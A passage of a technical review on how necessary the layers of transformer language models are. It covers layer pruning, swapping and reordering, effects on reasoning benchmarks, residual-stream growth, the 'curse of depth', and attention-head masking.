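Part of the disagreement with the bijection results may come from how the researchers measured damage. Balef and colleagues used ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. This score depends only on the order of the predictions. If skipping a layer changed every probability of 0.6 to 0.69 and every 0.9 to 0.99, the score would stay the same, but the entropy of the predictions would change substantially. Balef and colleagues saw the output's entropy keep changing in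 the last stage of some tabular models, after the predictions were good. Late layers that seem dispensable by ROC-AUC might therefore matter if the test measured how accurate the probabilities are.

An intervention can also have very different effects at different depths of a fine-tuned language model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removes the direction in the residual stream from which a probe reads information about the task. On a bracket-matching task, the damage to a 12-layer Pythia model peaked at layer 7, counting from 0, and was close to zero at the last layer, where the probe was most accurate. This shows that a probe may be able to read information from a layer's output that the model no longer needs. It doesn't show that the last layer is unnecessary, because the experiment removed one direction and not a whole layer.

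Balef and colleagues also tested whether depth was necessary by retraining a small tabular model in three versions: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that applied a single layer up to six times. The ordinary one-layer model was clearly worse than the others. The looped model performed almost as well as the six-layer model with about a fifth of its parameters, though both fell short of the best tabular models. The experiment was small, but it suggests that this kind of task requires several steps of computation more than it requires different layers.

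The damage from removing any single layer doesn't establish that the bijection model's layers are "distinct and non-interchangeable". A looped model applies the same layer repeatedly, yet skipping one pass could still leave the computation unfinished. Training a looped version of the bijection model would be a more direct test. If one layer applied six times matched the posterior as closely as six separate layers, the task would not require distinct layers, even if every pass were necessary.

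## Removing layers from large language models

Since 2024, researchers have been deleting whole layers from open-weight language models to make them cheaper to run. There are about 3.4 million ways to choose seven layers out of 32, too many to test in practice, so most methods rank the layers by a measure that is quick to compute.

### Choosing which layers to remove

Men and colleagues rank layers by "block influence", which measures how far a layer turns the residual stream away from its previous direction:

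BI(l) = 1 − mean of cos(h(l), h(l+1))

Here h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and the mean covers every token position in a set of sample texts (the calibration text). A layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged has a block influence of 0. The method, ShortGPT, deletes the layers with the lowest block influence.

Gromov and colleagues use the angular distance between the stream entering layer l and the stream n layers later:

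d(h(l), h(l+n)) = arccos(cos(h(l), h(l+n))) / π

The distance between the two vectors is 0 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite. The researchers measure it at the last token of each text, average it over many texts, and delete the n consecutive layers with the smallest distance.

If the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is 0.98, the layer's block influence is 0.02 and the angular distance is about 0.064. Both correspond to an angle of 11.5 degrees. Even with scores this small, the layer's contribution is about a fifth as long as the residual stream if the two are perpendicular.

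Scoring a block of layers as a whole can give a different answer from scoring each layer separately. Suppose ten consecutive layers each have a cosine of 0.98 between input and output. If each layer rotates the residual stream in a new direction, the angular distance across all ten is 0.20. If they all rotate it in the same direction, the distance is 0.64. If two layers exactly undo each other, the distance across the pair is 0, although each layer has a block influence above 0.

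Both measures are only proxies, because they describe how much the stream changes and not whether later layers use the change.

### The redundancy claim

Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters from four models, without further training. On 13 benchmarks, the shortened models kept 85% to 92% of their original average score. The table gives three of those benchmarks. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in XSum, it summarizes a news article.

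| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 25% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 25% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The introduction to the same paper gives Llama 2 13B's final MMLU score as 52.2 instead of 54.7. The drop is small either way, but the two 7-billion-parameter models almost completely lost the ability to summarise.

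The share of its score that a model keeps also overstates how much ability it retains. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing every answer would score 25%, which is 55% of Llama 2 7B's result. Men and colleagues report that Mamba-2.8B, a model without attention, kept 90% of its average score after losing a quarter of its parameters. But its MMLU score was only 26% to begin with, so it had little room to fall on that benchmark.

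The measured effect of removing layers can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Removing nine of the 32 layers in a compressed version of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, while the MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4. To answer an MMLU question, the model only has to rank the right option above three others, which it can still do when its probabilities for ordinary text have become much worse.

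Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Phi-2, and five models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to chance. It fell after they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

These thresholds were measured after healing, in which the researchers trained small adapter matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text while keeping the original weights fixed. For Llama 2, that is less than 0.02% of its two trillion training tokens. Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly but brought the loss on web text most of the way back to its original level.

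After healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily with each further removal, without jumping where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A healed model could therefore predict web text fairly well while scoring near chance on MMLU. The compressed Llama 2 7B showed the reverse, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the final one, without measuring anything. This worked badly before healing, but after healing it worked almost as well as the angular-distance method. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the remaining layers join and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. The small amount of training supports this, at least for the kind of knowledge MMLU tests.

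### Skipping, swapping and reordering

Deleting a layer removes its contribution, whereas swapping two layers keeps both contributions and changes only the order in which the model computes them. If A and B are neighbouring layers and h is the stream that enters the first of them, the two orders give:

Trained order: h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

Swapped order: h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

The results are close if neither layer's contribution depends much on the other's output. Running the layers in parallel tests this more strictly, because both receive h and neither receives the other's output.

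In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from language models and swapped adjacent ones. Without fine-tuning, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. The lower end of that range is a substantial loss, so "robust" here means only that the models still worked.

Lad and colleagues propose that the eight models they studied share four stages. The model first combines tokens with their local context, then builds up features, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally removes features that add noise. They call the last stage "residual sharpening", where "sharpening" refers to the next-token distribution, not to attention. If the stages are real, swapping neighbouring layers may do little harm because they usually belong to the same stage.

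In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped layers, changed their order and ran them in parallel, all without retraining. They found that the middle layers are surprisingly uniform. Performance was robust to all three changes on some kinds of problem but not on others, so robustness depends on the task as well as the model.

These experiments suggest that neighbouring layers do not often depend on each other in the way that induction requires. If A contained the previous-token head and B the induction head that uses its output, swapping the two layers or running them in parallel would break the mechanism. But swapping neighbours preserves the order of layers that are further apart, so an induction head could still use a previous-token head several layers below it.

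Sun and colleagues found that the lower and final layers differ from the middle layers, which are uniform. When Men and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Llama 2 7B and Baichuan2 7B, the initial layers and the last one were often the most critical. One reason may be that removing an early layer disturbs the input of almost every other layer, as Gromov and colleagues point out.

That explanation can't account for the importance of the last layer, which has no layers after it. Men and colleagues suggest that its feed-forward sublayer acts as part of the output classifier. In most of Gromov and colleagues' models, the blocks that include the last layer also have nearly the largest angular distances, so their simpler method always keeps it.

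### Why mathematics and long outputs suffer first

Removing any number of layers made Llama 2 70B less accurate on two reasoning tasks, HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To explain this, Gromov and colleagues considered whether the deeper layers might be needed for reasoning, or whenever a model has to write many tokens before giving its answer.

To test which explanation was right, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat as they removed layers, so they favour the first explanation. But writing out its reasoning lowered even the intact model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%, so the test is weak evidence about tasks in which the written steps help.

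Removing layers can make a long answer much less likely to be correct, even if it makes each step only slightly less accurate. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and any error spoils it. If each step's accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, the chance of a correct solution falls from 82% to 36%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question that depended on one such step would fall by only four percentage points. Men and colleagues suggest this kind of error accumulation as a reason for the collapse in performance on summaries.

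*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing layers can harm arithmetic even when errors can't accumulate across generated tokens. The researchers asked models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, which was always a single digit. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced its accuracy. When they removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families, average accuracy fell to 29%, and further training only partly restored it. Llama 3.1 8B recovered to about 50%, compared with 60% before the removal.

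The errors also appear inside longer solutions. One shortened model set up a problem about chickens correctly, then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B still wrote mostly fluent text after the removals that did the most harm to mathematics and coding. Removing layer 24 from Mistral 7B had the opposite effect, as the model still gave valid answers but kept rambling afterwards.

Multiple-choice mathematics shows the same pattern. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MathQA was sensitive to layer removal across more of the network than accuracy on HellaSwag. Removing early layers lowered MathQA accuracy by up to six percentage points, and removing middle layers also lowered it. Neither benchmark required the model to write a long solution.

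Shrestha and colleagues then compared groups of tasks. They used block influence to choose about a quarter of the layers to remove, then trained each shortened model on answers that the intact model wrote. The table shows how much of the original score each model kept, averaged separately over seven multiple-choice benchmarks and over four tasks that require written answers (GSM8K, two coding tests and XSum).

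| Model | Multiple-choice score kept | Written-answer score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 82% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 47% |

Part of the gap comes from guessing, which earns points on multiple-choice questions but almost none on written mathematics. If a model's MMLU score falls from 68% to 55%, it keeps 81% of its score but only 70% of its lead over chance. The loss also varies among written tasks. Llama 3.1 8B kept 76% of its GSM8K score but only 39% of its score on MBPP+, which requires writing code from a description.

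### Long chains of reasoning

The most sensitive tests involve models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a model trained to reason at length. They used block influence, deletion of the deepest layers, and LaCo, which merges neighbouring layers. One of their tests was AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

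With up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-8B solved about 45% of the AIME24 problems after losing one layer and 15% after losing two, averaged over the three methods. With only 512 tokens, it solved 35% and 8%. The model missing two layers therefore solved fewer than half as many problems with 8,192 tokens as the model missing one layer did with 512. On MMLU, by contrast, accuracy declined only gradually as more layers were removed using block influence.

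Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how much removing a single layer hurts performance. They write in their introduction that AIME24 accuracy collapses after one removal, but in their results that Qwen3-8B with one layer removed largely kept its ability to benefit from longer reasoning. The smaller s1.1-7B was more fragile, and removing almost any one of its layers reduced its performance. AIME24 has only 30 problems, though, so a single extra error changes the score by more than three points, and small differences between layers mean little.

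Many of the failed outputs were loops, which Wang and colleagues counted as outputs that repeated the same long phrase at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of outputs that looped rose from 10% to 40% with one layer removed by block influence, and to 100% with two removed. After LaCo merged two layers, only 10% of outputs looped, yet the model solved no more than 17% of the AIME24 problems even with adapter training, so looping doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature or penalising repetition didn't restore accuracy.

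### Whether more training restores reasoning

Wang and colleagues got their best recovery by fine-tuning the full model on 10,000 reasoning examples. This removed nearly all the loops and improved the versions of Qwen3-8B that had lost two or three layers, but those versions still performed far worse than the original, and the gap widened with longer reasoning.

After adapter training on 1,000 examples, accuracy depended heavily on which layers had been removed. With two layers removed, Qwen3-8B solved at most 20% of the AIME24 problems when the researchers had chosen the layers by block influence, and at most 57% when they had removed the two deepest layers other than the last. These scores are probably too high, because each is the best from five learning rates, selected on the same problems. They still suggest that the choice of layers can matter more than the number removed.

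Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen2.5 7B and eight from each of the other models. To give healing a better chance of working, they trained every parameter of the shortened models on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K training problems.

| Model | Intact | Best after removal and training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 46.1% | 11.3% |

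The shortened models can score higher than this. In the researchers' main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B reached 60.1% on GSM8K after losing a quarter of its layers, with adapters trained on general instructions. Mistral 7B reached 28.5% after they added reinforcement learning. The supposedly more favourable training therefore gave worse results for two of the three models, and a better training method might recover more of the lost accuracy.

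Much longer training may not be enough by itself. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, whose developers had removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. Its developers report better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions. Shrestha and colleagues claim only that recovery is hard with modest resources.

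Removing fewer layers does less damage. With two layers removed, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B kept roughly 85–90% of their original performance and ran 10–15% faster. Removing a quarter of the layers made the models about 30% faster but harmed their reasoning much more.

### Which layers look redundant depends on the test

A ranking of layers is useful only if it holds for the tasks the shortened model will be used for. Kim and colleagues tested this by choosing which layers to remove based on either perplexity on web text or the task margin, which measures how much higher a model scores the correct answer to a commonsense question than the wrong ones. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, using seven search methods.

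The layers removed under the perplexity objective mostly formed an unbroken run in the middle to late part of the network, while those removed under the task margin were scattered across the depth. The table gives average perplexity on three sets of text after removing seven layers with the simplest method, which scores each layer once.

| Objective used to choose layers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
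|---|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 10.2 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| Perplexity on web text | 19.4 | 21.0 | 25.4 |
| Margin on commonsense questions | 40.8 | 166 | 7,165 |

Layers that seem unnecessary for answering commonsense questions can therefore be essential for predicting text. The search method mattered far less under the perplexity objective. In Llama 3.1 8B, all seven methods gave average perplexities between 19.6 and 21.0. But the choice of search method affected accuracy on reasoning benchmarks about as much as the choice of objective did.

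Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy isn't a fixed property of a trained model. Their results come from a single random seed, and they changed the objective and the calibration text together, so either could have caused the different patterns.

Wang and colleagues calculated block influence for the same models on books and on mathematics problems, then listed the layers in the order that the method would remove them. For Qwen3-8B, the first three layers to remove were 20, 17 and 21 using books, but 2, 3 and 1 using problems from the MATH500 benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, the order hardly changed. The choice of text alone can therefore change which layers look redundant in some models.

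### Differences between model families

*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the streams entering every pair of layers in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the streams were similar mainly when the layers were close together. In the two Qwen3 models, even distant layers received fairly similar streams.

They summarise this with a locality score, calculated from the average cosine S over all pairs of layers:

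locality = −log₂ S

A high score means that similarity fades quickly with distance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.149 (an average cosine of 0.45), while Qwen3-8B scored 0.685 (an average cosine of 0.62). Yun and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but the models also had different training data, and nobody has varied architecture and training data separately.

The method groups layers with similar inputs, removes one layer from each group, and then takes the remaining layers to be removed from whichever group still has the most overlap. It never removes the first or last layer. A model with a lower locality score gets more groups, which spreads the removals over more of its depth.

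Kim and colleagues also removed seven layers from two of the same models, so their results are a useful comparison. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after the layers were removed, with no further training.

| How the layers were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Block influence | 63.4 | 231.0 |
| Groups of similar layers | 27.9 | 22.2 |
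| Perplexity after removing each layer alone | 14.7 | 17.5 |

Accounting for each model's pattern of similarity helped greatly, especially in Qwen3-8B, but directly measuring the damage from removing layers worked better still. Similarity is only a proxy for redundancy. Yun and colleagues caution that two layers can receive similar streams and still do different things.

### What kind of necessity these experiments test

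The effect of removing layers from a trained model without further training depends on how performance is measured. Many layers of Llama 2 70B are unnecessary for MMLU, but even small losses matter when the measure is the exact probabilities of the next token. Men and colleagues found that removing one layer from the compressed Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 8.03 to 8.37, an increase in loss of 0.06 bits per token.

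That is about the same size as the damage that Agarwal and colleagues treat as evidence that every layer of their bijection model matters. A tenfold rise in that model's entropy error would bring the error to 0.03 or 0.07 bits. One quantity is a loss and the other an error in entropy, so they aren't identical, but the apparent conflict between small models and language models comes partly from calling similar amounts of damage severe in one case and negligible in the other.

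Removing several layers together is a stronger test than removing them one at a time. If a model can still do a task after seven layers are removed at once, those seven weren't merely duplicating one another's function, though the remaining layers may be compensating for their loss.

Swapping layers or running them in parallel tests whether a model needs its layers in the order used during training. A model that performs well with two layers swapped may still need both, so these results are stronger evidence against a strict sequence of steps than against the need for each layer.

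After healing, models often answer knowledge questions nearly as well as they did before layers were removed, but their mathematics and long reasoning have so far recovered only partly. None of these experiments involved training a shallower model from scratch, since even Minitron began with layers taken from a deeper model, so they can't show how many layers a language model needs to learn the same abilities.

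## Why later layers change the computation less

Removing layers shows how much a model loses without them, but not what they were doing. Csordás and colleagues therefore measured how each layer changes the residual stream and how much later layers depend on it. They ran most of their tests on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K. They chose mathematics because removing layers hurts performance there most, which suggests that models solve such problems by building one result on another.

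### What each layer adds

Their first measure is the size of a layer's contribution relative to the stream that enters it:

‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same pattern.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each contribution and the stream. If the model stores features in perpendicular directions, a cosine of zero means the layer is adding new features, a negative cosine means it is erasing existing ones, and a positive cosine means it is strengthening them. After a short positive phase, most layers in the first half had negative cosines, and the sign switched to positive around the middle. This interpretation is approximate, because features may share directions and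 a layer can erase one feature while it writes another.

### Current and future tokens

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, in case some layers matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little.

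Still, skipping a later layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers do important work, but mostly independently of one another. They report the largest change across tokens, so a layer that matters greatly for a single token can look as important as one that matters for every token. Benchmark scores average over many questions, so skipping the first kind of layer could easily leave them almost unchanged.

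In another version of the test, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effects only on later tokens, so any effect had to pass through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers near the top. If this holds for the sentence about Anna's kettle, skipping layer 60 at "kettle" could change the model's prediction of the next word, but it would barely affect how the model later processes "it".

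A late layer can therefore be necessary at the token where the model is about to answer but unnecessary at most earlier tokens. This is consistent with Li and Janson's finding that attention in GPT-2 XL's late layers added almost nothing to the prediction at the last token.

### Refining a provisional prediction

The logit lens reads a provisional prediction from the stream at layer l:

p(l) = softmax(Norm(h(l)) W_out)

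Csordás and colleagues applied the model's output matrix, W_out, to the intermediate state at each layer l to get a provisional prediction, p(l). They compared p(l) with the final prediction using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, and the overlap between the five most likely tokens in each. By both measures, the provisional prediction began to approach the final one around the middle of the network, at about the depth where layers stopped affecting future tokens.

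They interpret this as iterative refinement, in which each layer slightly corrects a prediction already in the residual stream. Suppose each of 40 layers removes 10% of the remaining error. The final error is then 1.5% of the original. Skipping any one layer raises it to 1.6%, and skipping ten raises it to 4.2%. After a single skip, each later correction is only about 11% larger than before, so the later layers would seem to depend very little on the missing one.

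In such a model, every layer improves the prediction, but no particular layer is necessary. An induction head, however, can't locate the token it should attend to without information from an earlier head.

The later layers may do more than refine the prediction. The top-five overlap rises sharply in the second half of the network, so the leading candidates are still changing there, not just their probabilities. The logit lens detects information only in the form that the output matrix uses, so the answer might already be in the residual stream in another form, which the later layers then convert.

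### Whether harder problems use more depth

If a model solved a problem step by step across its layers, it should perform later steps in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average. They did this at one layer after another to see how far up the network the model still used that token. On an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, whether it belonged to an early or a late step. The result was less clear for a two-hop factual question.

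For a more systematic test, they calculated a depth score:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later layers at future tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 had effects, and these were equal, the score would be 20. The researchers used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

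This evidence against composition is weaker than it may seem. In Sanford and colleagues' construction, four hops require only one more layer than two, and 20 examples might not reveal such a small shift in an 80-layer model. The score also measures only effects on future tokens, so it would miss several steps performed at the same position.

To see what extra layers add, Csordás and colleagues compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The researchers infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

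That inference rests on a single pair of models. Even the best match can be incomplete, so the larger model may do some computation that the smaller one doesn't. Depth does seem to help in some way, because among 132 open base models, deeper ones scored higher even after controlling for width.

### How the residual stream outgrows its layers

One reason for the small relative contributions is that pre-norm layers keep adding to a stream that nothing shrinks. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation. Suppose each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The vectors are perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add up, and after L layers:

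E‖h(L)‖² = L

The stream's length is then about √L, and the next layer's contribution is 1/√L of it.

| Layers so far | Length of stream | Relative size of next contribution | Cosine between next layer's input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.99 |

Late layers would therefore have a low block influence even if every layer added a contribution of the same size. If the contributions all pointed in the same direction, the residual stream would grow in proportion to the number of layers, L, and after 64 layers each contribution would be 0.016 times the size of the stream.

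The same model can explain why late layers affect the prediction but have little effect on each other. In a sum of 80 such vectors, the contributions from layers 4 and 64 have the same length. The output matrix is applied to the whole sum, so both can affect the prediction directly. But the contribution from layer 64 changes the next layer's input less, and it has fewer layers left to influence.

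Training could offset this growth by making late layers write longer vectors. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training runs use, discourages this. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the models it examines, the variance of the stream grew substantially with depth while the variance of the sublayers' outputs grew only moderately.

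However, residual growth can't be the whole explanation. Alone, it would make the relative contributions decline smoothly, most steeply in the first few layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, they instead stayed level for the first half of the network and then dropped abruptly, so the model must have learned to use its two halves differently.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-norm for the weakness of the deeper layers. When the stream's standard deviation σ is large, a given change in the stream barely alters the layer's normalised input. The layer's derivative, which describes how its output stream responds to small changes in its input stream, then approaches the identity matrix:

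∂h(l+1)/∂h(l) = I + (a term that shrinks as σ grows)

They observed this in Llama 2 7B. Assuming that the vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed, they also prove that the residual stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. In the abstract, they state that it grows exponentially, which is stronger than what they prove.

A layer can contribute to the computation even when its derivative is close to the identity. The constant layer in the English–French example has exactly the identity as its derivative, yet a later neuron depends on that layer.

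The best evidence that pre-norm makes later layers matter less comes from two 130-million-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained, identical except for their normalisation. In the pre-norm model, they could remove most layers after the first with little loss on a multiple-choice science test. In the post-norm model, removing early layers did little harm, but removing deep ones lowered the score sharply. Models this small score poorly on such tests even when intact, so their scores can't drop much. Post-norm training failed at 250 million parameters and above, so it wasn't a practical solution.

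Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps pre-norm but multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. The table shows perplexity after training.

| Model size | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In the 130-million-parameter model, the scaling cut the largest variance from about 175 to 25, and removing deep layers did more damage than it did without the scaling. It isn't obvious why shrinking a layer's input would make the layer matter more. If outputs shrink in proportion to inputs, the relative contribution at layer 64 in the simple model above falls from 0.125 to about 0.06. The scaling can strengthen late layers only if training also enlarges their weights.

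Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found no such strengthening. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the depth score at both model sizes they trained, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It barely changed the larger model's loss, at 1.97 compared with 1.96. The larger model trained on 400 billion tokens, while the billion-parameter model in the table trained on 8.9 billion, so the benefit may fade with longer training.

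### Weighting the earlier layers

Instead of rescaling each layer's input, the Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, changed how the model combines the layers. Each sublayer receives a weighted average of all earlier outputs rather than their plain sum:

h(l) = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with α = softmax over i of w(l) · RMSNorm(vᵢ)

Here v₀ is the token's embedding, the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier sublayers, and w(l) is a vector that the model learns for sublayer l. According to *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), w(l) starts at zero, so all earlier outputs initially have equal weight. Because the weights add up to 1, the average can't be longer than the longest output, no matter how many layers there are.

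Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large models, so a version that stores less divides the layers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block, and averages over the blocks. The Kimi Team reports that this version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute and slowed the finished model by less than 2%. In a model with 48 billion parameters, of which three billion are active for each token, it made output sizes more even across depth and improved every benchmark result they measured. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), which proposes a competing design, found that output sizes still varied substantially under the block version.

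Researchers would have to remove layers from models trained with and without the change to test whether the model needs every layer, because more even outputs don't establish this. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that this design also makes the opening marker a much stronger sink for attention between tokens, which could make attention in the later layers look sharper.

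Moonshot AI, which developed attention residuals, uses them in its large model Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, the company credits several changes together with making training about 2.5 times as efficient, so that figure doesn't measure their effect alone.

### Tasks, training or architecture

Later layers also tend to have weak effects in protein models, so the pattern doesn't seem peculiar to predicting human language. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) tested 26 protein models from seven families. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, some by predicting the next amino acid and others by filling in masked ones. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on the processing of other positions, and the pattern was usually clearer in larger models. In the ESM2 family, models with at least 650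 million parameters made most of their improvement on a mutation test by the middle layers.

The study therefore rules out human language as the cause, but not the transformer architecture or token prediction. ESM3, which also processes protein structure, was an exception. Its performance on the mutation test hardly changed over the first 60% of its layers and improved mostly after that. In those early layers, its representations of sequence and structure were very similar, so the researchers suggest that it first aligns the two kinds of input and does its main processing later.

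Pre-norm alone can't explain the pattern either. Qwen3-32B has pre-norm layers, yet Csordás and colleagues found that it uses all of them. Its early layers seem to work independently, and from about layer 40 the model begins to combine information across tokens. The 8B and 14B models in the same family behave more like Llama.

Training affects how transformers use their later layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter transformers from scratch on arithmetic, the models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, and stronger still in a design that reuses the same layers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic produced little real change. These findings come from inspecting a few examples by hand, but they show that ordinary transformers can use more depth for harder problems.

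Kapl and colleagues made more use of the later layers by changing only how the model reached its full depth. They started with four layers and repeatedly inserted four more in the middle, copied from existing ones. They compared an existing method for choosing which layers to copy, MIDAS, with their own, LIDAS. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. "Reasoning primitives" are small synthetic tasks, such as tracking the values of variables.

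| Training method | Depth score compared with ordinary model | Loss | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Lower | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | Higher | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | Higher | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The increase in depth score was largest on mathematics. The grown models have the same architecture as the ordinary one, so at least some of the ordinary model's redundancy came from how it was trained.

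Models that used more depth didn't always reason better, though. LayerNorm Scaling beat MIDAS on the reasoning primitives despite having a lower depth score. After further training on mathematical text, LIDAS led the ordinary model on word problems by only 1.3 percentage points.

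## Whether sharp attention marks the layers that matter

If attention sharpens because later layers are converging on an answer, the heads with the most concentrated attention should be among those whose removal hurts the model's performance most. Testing this requires measuring both the entropy of each head's attention and the damage from removing that head in the same model, which few studies have done.

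### Masking the sharpest and the most diffuse heads

Chen and colleagues made both measurements on Qwen3-0.6B and found that the diffuse heads mattered more. In separate tests, they disabled the four heads whose attention was diffuse on all 11 of their tasks, the three heads whose attention was always sharp, and four sets of randomly chosen heads. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

| Test | Intact model | Diffuse heads masked | Sharp heads masked | Random heads masked |
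|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| GSM8K | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0–37.0 |
| MMLU | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
| Questions about long stories | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2–14.5 |
| Finding an item in a long text | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0–84.0 |

Masking just four of this model's 448 heads, less than 1%, removed most of its ability in mathematics. Chen and colleagues conclude that diffuse heads are hubs that gather information from the whole prompt. In the examples they plotted, these heads spread their attention over many distant tokens, with more on those relevant to the problem.

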